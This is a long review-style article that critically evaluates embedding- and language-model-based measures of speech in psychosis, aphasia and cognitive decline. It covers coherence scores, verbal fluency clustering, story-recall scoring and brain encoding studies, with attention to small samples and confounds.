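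Bedi and colleagues tested their coherence measure on chapters from six classic books, including *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*, by moving between 10 and 100 percent of the sentences to random places. The scores fell as more sentences moved, so the measure is sensitive to whether neighbouring sentences share a subject, at least in edited prose. But incoherent speech may be quite different from prose with shuffled sentences.

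### Predicting who would develop psychosis

The 34 participants were 14 to 27 years old and had mild or brief symptoms that put them at high risk. Each gave an open-ended interview of about an hour. Five of them developed psychosis within two and a half years. The researchers looked for features of the interviews that distinguished these five from the rest, and chose three: the minimum first-order coherence, the length of the longest phrase, and the frequency of words such as "that" and "which".

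The minimum is a fragile measure because one abrupt jump between two phrases in an hour of talk can determine it, and a longer interview has more chances to contain one. In a later account of the same interviews, the average uninterrupted answer was 182 words for the five who became ill and 130 for the others, so length may have contributed to the groups' difference in minimum coherence.

The three features place each person at a point in three-dimensional space. The classifier drew the smallest convex shape that contained everyone who stayed well and predicted psychosis for anyone outside it. Bedi and colleagues report 100 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for a classifier based on standard clinical ratings.

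The 100 percent accuracy is hard to reconcile with the described test, which left out one person at a time, drew the shape around the rest, and checked where the missing person fell. A solid shape has at least four corners, and each corner here is a person who stayed well. Leaving out that person shrinks the shape, so they fall outside it and are classified as a future patient. The test should therefore have misclassified at least four people, for an accuracy of at most 88 percent. The reported figure probably describes a shape drawn around all 29 people who stayed well, which doesn't test whether the method can predict outcomes for new people.

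The result is unlikely to be pure luck, because five people picked at random rarely all fell outside the shape around the others. But Bedi and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was too small for a separate test group and that their accuracy estimate might be too high.

Their own follow-up analysis suggests that coherence mattered less than the other two speech features. The combination of the three features that best matched the participants' symptom ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with those ratings, but its weights were −0.68 for phrase length, −0.54 for words like "which" and only −0.02 for coherence.

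In the larger follow-up, *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis*, Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018) studied 59 high-risk young people in Los Angeles, 19 of whom developed psychosis within two years. The participants had retold a story and answered questions about it, mostly in responses of fewer than 20 words, which were too short for comparing sentences. The researchers instead compared words five to eight places apart, so "semantic coherence" in this study is a different measure from the one in 2015. They trained a classifier on the Los Angeles transcripts and tested it on the 34 interviews from New York.

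| Test | People | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 speech classifier, New York | 34 (5 became ill) | 100% | 85% |
| Clinical ratings, New York | the same 34 | 79% | 85% |
| 2018 speech classifier, Los Angeles | 59 (19 became ill) | 83% | 68% |
| The Los Angeles classifier applied to New York | the 34 from 2015 | 79% | 85% |
| The Los Angeles classifier applied to recent-onset patients and healthy people | 37 (16 patients) | 72% | 57% |

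The fourth row is the most informative, because the classifier was tested on people it had not been fitted to. It correctly identified three of the five who became ill and 24 of the 29 who didn't. The clinical ratings identified two of the five and 25 of the 29, so both methods were right about 27 of the 34 people. Predicting that nobody would become ill would have been right about 29 people but would have identified none of the five future patients. The speech classifier ranked people by risk better than the clinical ratings did, scoring 0.72 against 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. With only five cases, both scores are very uncertain.

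Three correct predictions among 34 people are also a small basis for a clinical tool. Most people who meet the criteria for high risk never develop psychosis (*Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*, 2025), so false alarms are the main problem. The Los Angeles classifier flagged eight people in New York, and five of them did not develop psychosis.

These are two of only three studies in *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, a systematic review from April 2026, that specifically tested whether language features predict psychosis. Later, *Natural Language Processing markers in first episode psychosis* (Morgan, Diederen and colleagues, 2021) followed 25 high-risk people for an average of seven years. Eight developed psychosis, and their coherence scores had not differed from those of the other 17. With so few people,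 the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### Lower similarity, then higher

Early researchers assumed that disordered thinking makes people jump between unrelated ideas, which would lower the similarity between their words. The idea goes back to the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who described a "loosening of associations" in schizophrenia more than a century ago. Several recent studies have found higher similarity instead, which researchers explain as a "shrinking semantic space" in which patients' words stay unusually close together.

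Alonso-Sánchez, Ford and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive changes in descriptive discourse in First Episode Schizophrenia*, recorded 46 patients and 36 healthy people describing pictures for a minute each. Half of the patients had never taken antipsychotic drugs, and the rest had taken them for a few days. The average cosine similarity between all the words in a description was 0.352 for the patients and 0.334 for the healthy group. Among the patients, the score was unrelated to clinicians' ratings of disorganised thinking but higher in those who processed information slowly.

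The researchers suggest that describing a picture well requires holding back words that come to mind only because they are closely associated with the last one. A patient who can't do this would produce strings of related words and leave out parts of the picture. They don't call their measure "coherence" because they see coherence as something a listener experiences, not a property of the text.

Morgan and colleagues also used one-minute picture descriptions, and found lower coherence scores in 16 first-episode patients than in 13 healthy people. The two teams' results may conflict partly because Alonso-Sánchez and colleagues compared single words, while Morgan and colleagues compared vectors for whole sentences, which depend on sentence length.

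Suppose every word vector is the sum of a topic part m, which all the words in a description share, and a part specific to the word. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and have an average squared length of s², the cosine between the averages of two n-word sentences is roughly

cos ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²/n)

If s² is four times ‖m‖², two eight-word sentences have a cosine of about 0.67 and two four-word sentences about 0.50. Longer sentences score higher because averaging over more words cancels more of the differences between them. A speaker who splits every eight-word sentence in two gets a much lower score while using the same words.

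Morgan and colleagues used a more refined average, but their scores still rose with sentence length, and their patients spoke in shorter sentences. They did not adjust for sentence length. The difference in coherence remained after they adjusted for IQ and schooling, but disappeared after they adjusted for working memory. It also wasn't significant when the same people talked freely instead of describing pictures.

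Sentence length can't be the whole explanation, because Elvevåg's and Corcoran's teams both found lower similarity between words. Studies also differ in the stage of the illness, the task and the embedding model, and researchers often try many versions of the score. According to Just, Bröcker and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of natural language processing methods capturing semantic incoherence*, one team tried 20 models and only four separated patients from healthy people. Another tried 13 scores on high-risk people, and none of the differences survived correction for multiple tests. In *Coherence models in schizophrenia* (2019), one model gave healthy people higher scores and the others showed no significant difference.

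Parola and colleagues tested whether automated coherence measures generalise across languages. Just and colleagues cite that study as evidence that the measures have limited generalisability. A different review cites it both among the studies that found lower similarity in patients and, for Danish, among those that found higher similarity. If patients score lower than controls in one language and higher in another, the score can't have a fixed clinical meaning.

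### Word count, pictures and the appeal to brain prediction

*Approximating the semantic space* (Palominos, He and colleagues, 2024) opens with that review of the evidence and is also a clear example of the proxy inference. It justifies measuring distances between word vectors by noting that the angles between them reflect people's intuitions about similarity and that language models have shown "marked potential to predict brain activity". People's intuitions are relevant evidence to the extent that they agree with the cosines, but brain prediction is not, because an encoding model reweights the embedding's dimensions and a cosine uses them as they are.

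This careful study compared 129 German speakers, of whom 42 had schizophrenia or a related disorder, 43 had major depression and 44 were healthy volunteers. Each described four pictures, using about 264 words per picture. The researchers calculated the similarity between neighbouring words with fastText and with BERT, then compared the groups with a regression that also included word count, sentence length and which picture was described.

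Neither clinical group differed from the healthy volunteers in mean similarity. With BERT, however, longer descriptions had lower mean similarity, with a correlation of −0.57, so word count alone accounted for about a third of the variation. With fastText, the correlation was practically zero. Saying little is a common symptom of schizophrenia, and it would tend to raise a patient's BERT score. A researcher who ignored word count could mistake the higher score for a sign of a shrinking semantic space.

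The choice of picture also affected the similarity scores. Palominos and colleagues averaged the sentence embeddings in each description, and a simple classifier using these averages identified the picture 97 percent of the time and the speaker's group 65 percent of the time. They call the 65 percent chance performance, although guessing among three groups of similar size would be right only about a third of the time. Each person contributed four descriptions, so some of the classifier's accuracy on groups may have come from recognising individuals. The embeddings contained much more information about the picture than about the diagnosis.

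These results mean that patients' scores aren't comparable if one clinic uses a picture of a single person and another uses a crowded scene. Free conversation avoids this problem but lets people choose the topic, which will also change the scores. Interviewers can affect a transcript too. In Morgan and colleagues' study, first-episode patients fell silent more often and received more prompts to continue than healthy people did.

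Palominos and colleagues did find group differences in other measures, and they interpret these as signs of a shrinking semantic space. In the schizophrenia group, the similarity between neighbouring words rose and fell less often, the most similar pair was more similar, and the sentence vectors took up a smaller volume. But the total distance from word to word was greater in the same patients, which on its own would suggest a wider space.

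The volume is the hardest of these measures to interpret, because the researchers had to compress vectors of 1,024 numbers to five before calculating it. They used t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together but doesn't preserve distances. A weakness of the total distance is that it depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. With this many measures and two word-embedding models, some differences would reach significance by chance. The findings are worth testing in a new study, but they don't support using mean similarity as a measure of coherence.

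### Comparing the scores with human judgements

Few of the studies that call similarity "coherence" asked people to rate the coherence of the same speech. He, Grodzki and colleagues (2026) did so in *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts*, after testing the measures on ordinary writing.

With fastText, the mean similarity between neighbouring words in the sentence "A fox jumped over the tree" is 0.160. The scrambled version, "fox tree jumped over the a", scores higher, at 0.194. It also scores higher with BERT (0.512 against 0.465) and GPT-2 (0.982 against 0.981). One likely reason is that scrambling puts "fox" next to "tree", and both belong in the same kind of scene.

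A single sentence isn't enough evidence, so He and colleagues used 4,800 English texts, 1,002 Danish texts and 500 Chinese essays that experts had already rated for coherence on a three-point scale. They calculated 131 measures for each text. Most summarised the similarities between words or sentences, for example by their mean, spread or change through the text. Two measured how predictable the text was.

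A measure passed if its correlation with the ratings had the same sign in all three languages and was significant in each, or significant in two and nearly so in the third. Only six of the 131 passed. Less coherent texts had:

- lower average similarity between neighbouring sentences
- a lopsided distribution of sentence similarities, with mostly low values and a few high ones
- sentences further from the average of the preceding text
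- less clustering in a network that links similar words
- less predictable sentences
- less predictable words

All the correlations were weaker than 0.3 except the one for word predictability in English, which was −0.36. Mean similarity between neighbouring words was not among the six. When computed with fastText, it did not correlate significantly with coherence in any language. With BERT, it was higher in more coherent English texts, lower in more coherent Chinese ones, and unrelated to coherence in Danish.

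The paper's title slightly overstates these results, because average similarity between sentences did pass. This fits the book-shuffling test, where the score fell as sentences were moved out of order. Sentence similarity probably tracks whether a text stays on its subject, which is one part of coherence.

Noise in the human ratings also lowers any correlation with them, much as a noisy brain recording lowers a brain score. When three experts rated the patients' speech, their agreement was only fair, with a reliability of 0.57 for their average. A correlation of 0.30 with such ratings would correspond to about 0.40 with perfectly reliable ones. That is still far too weak for judging a single patient, because a measure that correlates at 0.40 with coherence accounts for only 16 percent of its variation.

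For word predictability, He and colleagues used perplexity, which comes from the surprisal of each word:

perplexity = exp( (1/n) Σ −ln p_i )

Here p_i is the probability a language model gives to word i, and n is the number of words. If every word had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. A high value means the model predicted the text poorly. Perplexity depends on grammar, spelling and phrasing as well as meaning, so He and colleagues don't regard it as a strictly semantic measure.

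### What related to coherence in patients

He and colleagues then analysed picture descriptions from 94 English speakers: 29 healthy people, 18 at high risk of psychosis, 29 in a first episode and 18 with chronic schizophrenia. Human raters judged the first-episode patients clearly less coherent than the healthy group, and the chronic patients somewhat less coherent. Among the patients, lower ratings went with more severe delusions (a correlation of −0.42), more unusual thoughts (−0.37) and more disorganised thinking (−0.39). The ratings were therefore clinically relevant, even though agreement between raters was modest.

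They tested the six computed measures that had passed, plus mean word similarity from fastText and from BERT, against these ratings. Three of the eight were significantly related to coherence after adjustment for age, sex, education and diagnosis.

| Measure | Direction in less coherent speech | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Skewness of sentence similarities | more lopsided | 0.004 |
| Mean word similarity, BERT | lower | 0.039 |
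| Perplexity | higher | 0.047 |

A strict correction for eight tests would require a p value of about 0.006, and only skewness would pass. BERT's word similarity does better here than the paper's overall message suggests, but the sign of its effect had already differed between English and Chinese texts. In further analyses, perplexity was mainly informative for first-episode patients and skewness for chronic ones. These groups contain 29 and 18 people, so the difference should be replicated in a new sample before anyone relies on it.

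The 29 healthy people and 29 first-episode patients also had their brains scanned at rest. In people whose speech was judged more coherent, the default mode network differed more from the areas for movement and touch in its pattern of connections with the rest of the brain. This links human judgments of coherence to the brain without using embeddings, but it was the only significant result of three such tests.

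He and colleagues acknowledge that written texts differ from spoken picture descriptions, so a measure that failed on essays might still work on speech. But the evidence from patients' speech is also mixed. Just and colleagues recorded 71 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder in Berlin as they talked about sadness, fear, anger and happiness. They averaged the word vectors in each sentence, once with word2vec and once with GloVe, and measured how similar neighbouring sentences were to each other and how similar each sentence was to the whole answer.

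The two scores correlated at 0.97 in one embedding model and 0.92 in the other. Scores from different models correlated at only 0.49 to 0.58, although both models were trained at least partly on German Wikipedia. The choice of embedding therefore changed which patients counted as incoherent far more than the choice of formula did.

The word2vec scores agreed with clinicians' ratings of disorganised symptoms, with correlations of −0.31 and −0.36, but the GloVe scores did not. All four scores correlated more consistently with negative symptoms, such as emotional withdrawal and a lack of spontaneous speech, at −0.26 to −0.31. Just and colleagues suggest that this link could still be useful, because negative symptoms often appear before the first episode. However, a low "coherence" score may indicate a withdrawn patient as readily as a disorganised one.

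The scores also added nothing to what clinicians already knew. Patients with lower word2vec scores had spent more days in hospital during the previous six months, but the link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for symptoms. Among the 54 patients who came back about six months later, no score predicted any outcome after the researchers adjusted for that outcome's earlier value. The sample was small and most patients were taking medication, so the study could have missed a weak effect.

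### Classifying patients without measuring coherence

Defenders of the scores can reply that a test may be useful even if nobody knows what it measures. Doctors use many markers that predict a disease without explaining it. If similarity scores reliably separated patients from healthy people, it might not matter whether they reflected coherence, sentence length or word repetition.

This is a fair argument, but it requires at least that patients' scores differ from healthy people's in a consistent direction, and they don't. *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks* (2026) compared 104 Japanese patients with 101 healthy people and found that the patients' words were more similar to each other in free conversation. A program that learned from the early American studies to treat low similarity as a warning sign would do badly on these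 data. Combined with the patients' lower use of adverbs and of the particles that mark a noun's role, the higher similarity separated the groups with a score of 0.87 (0.5 is guessing). That is a good result, but two of the three features are grammatical and don't need an embedding.

A useful coherence score should also add information that simpler measurements miss. Ben Moshe, Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The contribution of prosody to machine classification of schizophrenia*, with 23 male patients and 25 healthy men who spoke Hebrew. They compared features of the voice, such as pitch and pauses, with features of the transcript designed to capture incoherence. The voice features separated the groups better, and adding the text features improved the result only slightly. The patients were in hospital and on medication, which could change how they sounded, and the two groups differed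 in age and education. The comparison may therefore overstate the value of the voice features, but it shows how well a program can classify patients without using the meaning of their words.

Researchers who want to use the scores only for classification could settle this by fixing the embedding, the task and the cut-off in advance, then testing them on new patients against word count, sentence length and a clinician's rating. Corcoran and colleagues came closest when they applied their Los Angeles classifier to data from New York, where it was only as accurate as the clinical ratings. But they first had to rescale and rotate the New York data to align it with the Los Angeles data, which a clinic couldn't do for one new patient.

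Separating patients from healthy volunteers is also easier than telling one disorder from another, which is what clinicians usually have to do. He and colleagues note that researchers have reported changes in semantic similarity in bipolar disorder and Alzheimer's disease too, and Palominos and colleagues saw changes in related measures in depression. An unusual score could therefore come from any of several illnesses, and a clinician who doesn't know what the score measures can't tell which.

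## Scoring naming, word lists and retold stories, and testing the method on patients' brains

Coherence scores are hard to check because nobody can say in advance what a coherent answer would contain. Three other clinical tests are easier to check. In picture naming, the examiner knows the right word, and in story recall, the examiner has the original story. In verbal fluency, where people list as many animals as they can in a minute, the examiner at least knows the category. A trained person and a program can score the same answers, and researchers can measure how well the two agree.

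### Naming pictures

The Philadelphia Naming Test, a standard test for people with aphasia, has 175 scorable pictures. Clinicians sort each answer into one of seven categories, depending on whether it is a real word, is related to the target in meaning and sounds like the target. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats two words as similar in sound if they share a first sound, a last sound, a stressed vowel or any two sounds. By these rules, answers to a picture of a spoon fall into the following categories.

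| Answer | Related in meaning? | Similar in sound? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spoons" | same word | same word | correct |
| "fork" | yes | no | semantic |
| "spatula" | yes | yes | mixed |
| "moon" | no | yes | formal |
| "tiger" | no | no | unrelated |
| "spoom" | not a word | yes | neologism |
| "you eat soup with it" | a description | a description | no response |

A pronouncing dictionary can show whether a wrong answer sounds like the target word, and embeddings can help judge whether it is related in meaning. The simplest program calculates the cosine between the target, such as "spoon", and the answer, then compares it with a cut-off. If "fork" scored 0.7, "moon" scored 0.2 and the cut-off were 0.4, "fork" would be a semantic error and "moon" a formal one. "Bowl" would probably also score above the cut-off, because cosines capture association as well as similarity. This matters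 little here, since clinicians usually count any related wrong word as a semantic error.

Yang and colleagues trained a classifier instead of using a cut-off. They started with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and trained it further on 3,160 answers that speech-language pathologists had already sorted. The model received the target, the answer and six yes-or-no facts, such as whether the first sounds match and whether the answer is in the dictionary. It chose the same category as the clinicians for 89 percent of answers. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by chance, was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These results strongly support a classifier trained on clinicians' decisions, but they are only weak evidence for raw cosines, which have had no such training.

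A program that agrees with clinicians also follows their scoring conventions. *Types of naming errors in chronic post-stroke aphasia* counts persistent visual mistakes, such as "house" for a garage, as semantic errors, although the patient may have misread the drawing. *The Brain Network of Naming* accepts "edephant" for "elephant" as correct, while Yang and colleagues' rules would class it as a neologism. A patient who is asked to name a spoon and says "you eat soup with it" evidently knows what it is, but gets the same score as one who stays silent.

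Dialect is another likely source of error. If a picture is labeled "faucet" and a British patient says "tap", the rules count a semantic error, because "tap" is a different real word with a related meaning, unless someone has added it to the accepted answers. Cosine similarity can't fix this, because "sink" may be as close to "faucet" as "tap" is. The dictionary that Yang and colleagues used also records North American pronunciation, and a regional word missing from it could be scored as an invented one.

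Even correct scoring doesn't make two tests comparable, because some pictures are harder to name than others. *Grammatical Class Effects Across Impaired Child and Adult Populations* found that, in people whose main problem is finding words, success in naming objects depended on how early in life people learn the word, how easily they can imagine the object and how complex the picture is.

### Listing animals

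Examiners usually count the words in a verbal fluency test, but the order of the words is also informative. In an example from *Subcategory vs category fluency*, someone says "chicken, cow, donkey, condor, eagle, finch". A human scorer finds a cluster of three farm animals, then a switch, then a cluster of three birds.

*Causal contributions of left inferior and medial frontal cortex* automated this with fastText. The program counts a switch whenever the cosine between one word and the next falls below the median similarity of the word pairs in that category. Suppose the median is 0.50 and the cosines are as follows.

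| Step | Made-up cosine | Program's decision |
|---|---|---|
| chicken to cow | 0.62 | same cluster |
| cow to donkey | 0.55 | same cluster |
| donkey to condor | 0.28 | switch |
| condor to eagle | 0.58 | same cluster |
| eagle to finch | 0.44 | switch |

The program finds two switches where the human scorer found one. It requires at least two words for a cluster, so "finch" is left over and the average cluster size falls from 3 to 2.5. If researchers calculate the median from the steps that people actually made, about half of all steps necessarily count as switches. The program can then show that one person switched more than another, but not whether people in general switched a lot or a little. Yoshihara and Itaguchi (2025), in *A Japanese LDA model for automatic clustering analysis*, instead group words with a topic model, which learns from a large body of text which words tend to belong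 to the same topics.

Similarity between successive words carries some diagnostic information. *Leveraging relatedness‐based measures in people with language disorders*, a scoping review, describes a model by Johns and colleagues that used this similarity to tell healthy people from people with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, which is memory loss less severe than dementia. Besides word vectors, the model used word frequency and how alike the animals look or sound. Nicodemus and colleagues used fluency measures based on LSA to tell patients with schizophrenia from healthy people. A program can separate groups like these without placing cluster boundaries where a trained scorer would.

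Clusters also have more than one possible explanation, and *Different Markers of Semantic–Lexical Impairment Allow One to Obtain Different Information* describes two. In one, related animals are close together in a person's memory, so thinking of a cow brings a donkey to mind. In the other, people search deliberately, finishing the farm animals before they start on the birds. Neuropsychologists tend to link clustering to stored knowledge and the temporal lobe, and switching between clusters to flexible search and the frontal lobe. Someone who knows plenty of birds but is slow to change strategy may therefore switch as rarely as someone who has forgotten them.

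Unusual but correct lists are a problem for every version of the score. A person who says "owl, hedgehog, bat" has named a cluster of nocturnal animals, but the program may count two switches. The static vector for "bat" also reflects cricket and baseball, and the one for "seal" reflects envelopes and plumbing. Rare animals such as the axolotl occur in few texts, so their vectors are less reliable, which penalises the people who know the most animals.

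### Retelling a story

In a story recall test, a person hears a short story and retells it immediately, after a delay, or both. *Developing New Digital Markers for Mild Cognitive Impairment* describes the usual scoring, in which a trained examiner counts how many key terms the person recalled accurately. An embedding program instead converts the story and the retelling into one vector each and calculates the cosine between them.

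Suppose the story is "the doctor found the nurse on the gravel" and the program averages the made-up vectors for "doctor", "nurse" and "gravel". Scores run from 0 to 100, as in the study described next.

- "A doctor found a nurse" scores 87, although it leaves out where she was.
- "There was some gravel" scores 28.
- "The nurse found the doctor on the gravel" scores 100, although it reverses what happened.

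A real sentence encoder would score the reversed version below 100 but probably still high, since the encoders in the role-swapping experiment overrated such pairs. An examiner who mechanically ticked off key terms would make the same mistake.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures*, Ashish and Turner (2026) analysed data from 7,268 people who took a story-retelling test on their phones at home. Of these, 574 said a health professional had told them they had a memory problem, mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease or another dementia. Their immediate retellings averaged 57 out of 100 for similarity to the story, compared with 70 for everyone else.

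The gap is about one standard deviation, which is large for a group difference but too small to show which individuals have a diagnosis. If scores follow a bell curve, about a sixth of the people without a diagnosis scored below the average for those with one. That would be more than 1,000 people, compared with fewer than 300 people with a diagnosis who scored that low.

The researchers then tested how much speech improved predictions based on age, gender, race, education and a questionnaire about everyday memory and thinking. They fitted their models to three-quarters of the people and tested them on the other 1,817. Adding speech raised the score for separating people with and without a diagnosis from 0.827 to 0.853, where 0.5 is guessing. With two more memory questions in the questionnaire, the score rose from 0.857 to 0.875. The full model flagged about 550 people, 125 of whom had reported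 a diagnosis, and missed 18 others who had.

These gains are small but credible. They don't show how much the embedding contributed, because the researchers added the two cosine scores together with word count, speaking rate and the density of ideas. The diagnoses were also self-reported. People who know they have a diagnosis are likely to say they worry about their memory, as 97 percent of them did, so the questionnaire probably performed better here than it would in people nobody has assessed.

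A cut-off score that works with one embedding model may not work with another. *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments* compared retellings with the right story and with unrelated ones. Every embedding model gave the right story a higher score, but the raw scores and the gap between right and unrelated stories depended heavily on the model. Standardising the scores removed these differences between models, so a clinic would need reference scores from healthy people for the exact model it uses.

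### Asking a language model for the score

A large language model can also read the retelling and score it directly. In *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o corrected transcripts from 28 people, half with mild cognitive impairment, and the scoring criteria that human raters used. Its scores correlated with the raters' at 0.65 for both immediate and delayed recall. This moderate correlation leaves more than half of the variation in the human scores unexplained. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so current ones may well agree better with human raters.

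We can't tell from this result and Ashish and Turner's which approach is better, because one measures agreement with raters and the other measures how well scores separate diagnostic groups. The closest direct comparison is still the role-swapping experiment, where GPT-4 did better than every embedding. Direct scoring also has the practical advantage that a clinician can see which details the patient missed, because the model can answer separate questions about each one.

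Scoring retellings with a language model has a weakness with the patients who most need testing. *Reconstructing impaired language using generative AI for people with aphasia* tested language models on reconstructing the sentences that people with aphasia had intended. Wrong words, sound substitutions and invented words all made the reconstructions less accurate. A model that scores a retelling could misread it for the same reasons, or correct a mistake that it should have counted.

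Neither approach needs support from brain recordings, since a good brain score doesn't help if a program regularly marks "tap" wrong. The relevant evidence is whether the program agrees with trained scorers at least as closely as they agree with each other, when tested on new patients with different accents, dialects and levels of education.

### Encoding models in people with aphasia

Brain evidence would matter for a claim that a score measures how a patient's brain handles meaning. Almost all the recordings described so far come from healthy adults or people with epilepsy. Vuyyuru and Raju (2026), in *Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia*, note that encoding models are still rarely used in clinical groups, and the studies that exist are mostly small.

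Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, scanned two people with aphasia and three healthy people. They trained encoding models and decoders on the healthy people's responses to many stories. Everyone also watched an hour of silent films and listened to three hours of stories, and the researchers used these shared scans to work out how each patient's responses corresponded to those of the healthy people. In cortex that the strokes had spared, concepts were organised much as in healthy people. The decoders also recovered the gist of new films and stories.

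*Decoding concept representations in aphasia after stroke*, an April 2026 preprint, reports similar results for people with different kinds of aphasia. With material that involved no language, patients and healthy people processed similar amounts of information. These results are promising for devices that could help people communicate. But a map that starts from healthy people's data probably tends to look healthy, because the patient's recordings mainly determine how it fits onto the patient's brain.

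In *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026) used only each person's own recordings. Six people with aphasia and eight healthy people looked at 57 pictures many times over several sessions and silently thought of each object's features. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the brain patterns with four models of meaning, after removing the effect of visual similarity.

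| Model of meaning | Mean correlation, aphasia | Mean correlation, healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Exp48 (people's ratings of 48 aspects of experience) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| word2vec | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| WordNet (a hierarchy of categories) | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Only Exp48, whose vectors come from people's judgements about sights, movements and feelings, had a significant match after correction for multiple tests, and only in the healthy group. The two static embeddings did not reliably match either group, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a weak match.

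The researchers then used Exp48 to identify which of two pictures a person had been looking at, where guessing is right half the time. They were right 71 percent of the time for the people with aphasia and 69 percent for the healthy group. Among the patients, accuracy was unrelated to the severity of their aphasia, their scores on tests of meaning or sound, or the size of the stroke. Across all 14 people, it correlated strongly (0.84) with the reliability of the recordings. Six patients are too few to rule out a link with language ability, but the correlation with reliability suggests that ranking patients by how well a model predicts their brain activity may partly rank them by how reliable their recordings are.

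There is even less evidence for contextual embeddings. *Neural Decoding of the Semantics of Silently Imagined Answers* (Anderson, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes work in progress in which people were asked questions about fictional characters and the researchers used GPT-2 embeddings to look for the silently imagined answers in fMRI. They detected the answers in 13 healthy people. In four people with speech problems after a stroke, they report only tentative evidence, with the signal arriving later and in different parts of the default mode network.

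### Schizophrenia, cognitive decline and ageing

Vuyyuru and Raju reanalysed fMRI recordings of people with schizophrenia and healthy people listening to words, sentences and reversed speech. They predicted the responses using two speech-recognition-style models, BERT and simpler features such as the timing of the sounds. Across all participants, the speech models significantly improved the predictions in several regions. BERT, the only one of the three models that works from text, did not significantly improve them in any region. Word lists and short sentences give a contextual model little context, so this was not a favourable test for BERT.

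The models predicted the patients' brain activity slightly better than the healthy people's in all 12 regions, but none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The p values seem to come from far fewer people than the 71 in the dataset. For the early auditory cortex, the researchers report t = 3.40 and p = 0.021, whereas groups of 46 and 25 would give a p value of about 0.002 or less. The comparison probably included only a handful of people, so it is poor evidence for or against a difference.

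In the largest study, *Large Language Model-based FMRI Encoding of Language Functions*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2024) scanned 95 older adults in Hong Kong who had mild cognitive impairment or were at risk of it, while they watched an 11-minute clip from a Cantonese film. An encoding model based on Llama 2 predicted the recordings more accurately for people who scored higher on a general cognitive test. Prediction accuracy correlated with test scores at about 0.25 for the whole brain and 0.37 in the left middle temporal gyrus, an area important for language.

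The predictions were very weak, explaining less than 1 percent of the variation in the recordings, and the researchers tested each person on only about two minutes of film. They used a plain correlation, so age or education could account for some of the link with cognition. Wang and colleagues suggest that people with better cognition may have followed the dialogue more closely, or that their brains may have processed context more like Llama 2. Their data can't distinguish paying attention from understanding. The film's pictures also conveyed some of the story, so a viewer who missed the dialogue could still have understood part of it.

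Studies of healthy ageing have found both weaker and stronger links between language features and brain activity in older people. *Dissociable electrophysiological measures of natural language processing* recorded EEG while people listened to a story and found that older listeners responded less strongly than younger ones to how much each word's meaning differed from its context. Among the older listeners, those with the weakest response also did worst on verbal fluency. *Linguistic information may compensate for age-related decline in attentional filtering* found that features based on word probabilities predicted brain activity better in older people. It interprets this as compensation, with older listeners relying more on context because they hear less well. If that is right, a high brain score can be a sign that a listener is having difficulty.

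There seems to be no comparable encoding study of people with autism, and the Hong Kong study stops short of established dementia.

### From a healthy average to one patient

An encoding model fitted to healthy people predicts a typical response. When it predicts a patient's brain activity badly, the patient's response differs from the typical one or the recording is noisier, and the score alone doesn't show which. For example, a patient who moves more in the scanner has a lower noise ceiling and will get a lower raw score than a healthy person, even if the model fits both brains equally well.

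Correcting for noise would still leave several explanations. The patient may have heard the speech poorly. In *Neural tracking of natural speech*, the EEG of 26 people with aphasia followed changes in a story's loudness less closely than that of healthy people, and a problem at that stage would also weaken the response to meaning. The patient may have stopped paying attention, or the stroke may have moved a function to another area. Finding a task too hard may by itself change a patient's brain activity, so *Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex* adjusted the task to each person's performance when comparing 70 people with aphasia with 45 healthy people.

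The same problem affects scores based on a patient's answers. Naming a spoon requires seeing it, knowing what it is, finding the word, assembling its sounds and saying them, and a failure at any of these steps lowers the score. The type of error gives a clue, since "fork" suggests a different problem from "spoom". But a patient may say "fork" either because their idea of a spoon has become vague or because the wrong word came to mind first.

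Yang and colleagues also tried to reproduce patients' errors in a damaged model. They added random noise to one layer at a time of LLaVA, a model that can name pictures, and sorted its mistakes into the same seven categories. They tried 4,000 settings, with 50 random choices of what to disturb in each. For 98 percent of 278 patients, they found a damaged model whose error counts matched the patient's in at least six categories, allowing for normal variation between test sessions. They suggest that such models could become "digital twins" of patients.

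The 98 percent figure uses the best of the 50 random versions. The median version at the same setting matched 56 percent of patients, and the best of five damaged models picked at random matched 35 percent. Luck alone doesn't explain the matches, but many kinds of damage can produce similar error counts, so a match doesn't show what is wrong with the patient.

Clinicians can narrow down the cause of a naming error by adding tests that leave out some of the steps in naming. In the Pyramids and Palm Trees Test, a patient sees three pictures and chooses which of two goes with the third, without speaking. Swiderski and colleagues' six patients got 94 percent right on average, but named only 135 of 174 pictures correctly. Their knowledge of the objects was mostly intact, and the difficulty lay somewhere between knowing an object and saying its name. A cosine score for their naming errors could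 not have shown this on its own.
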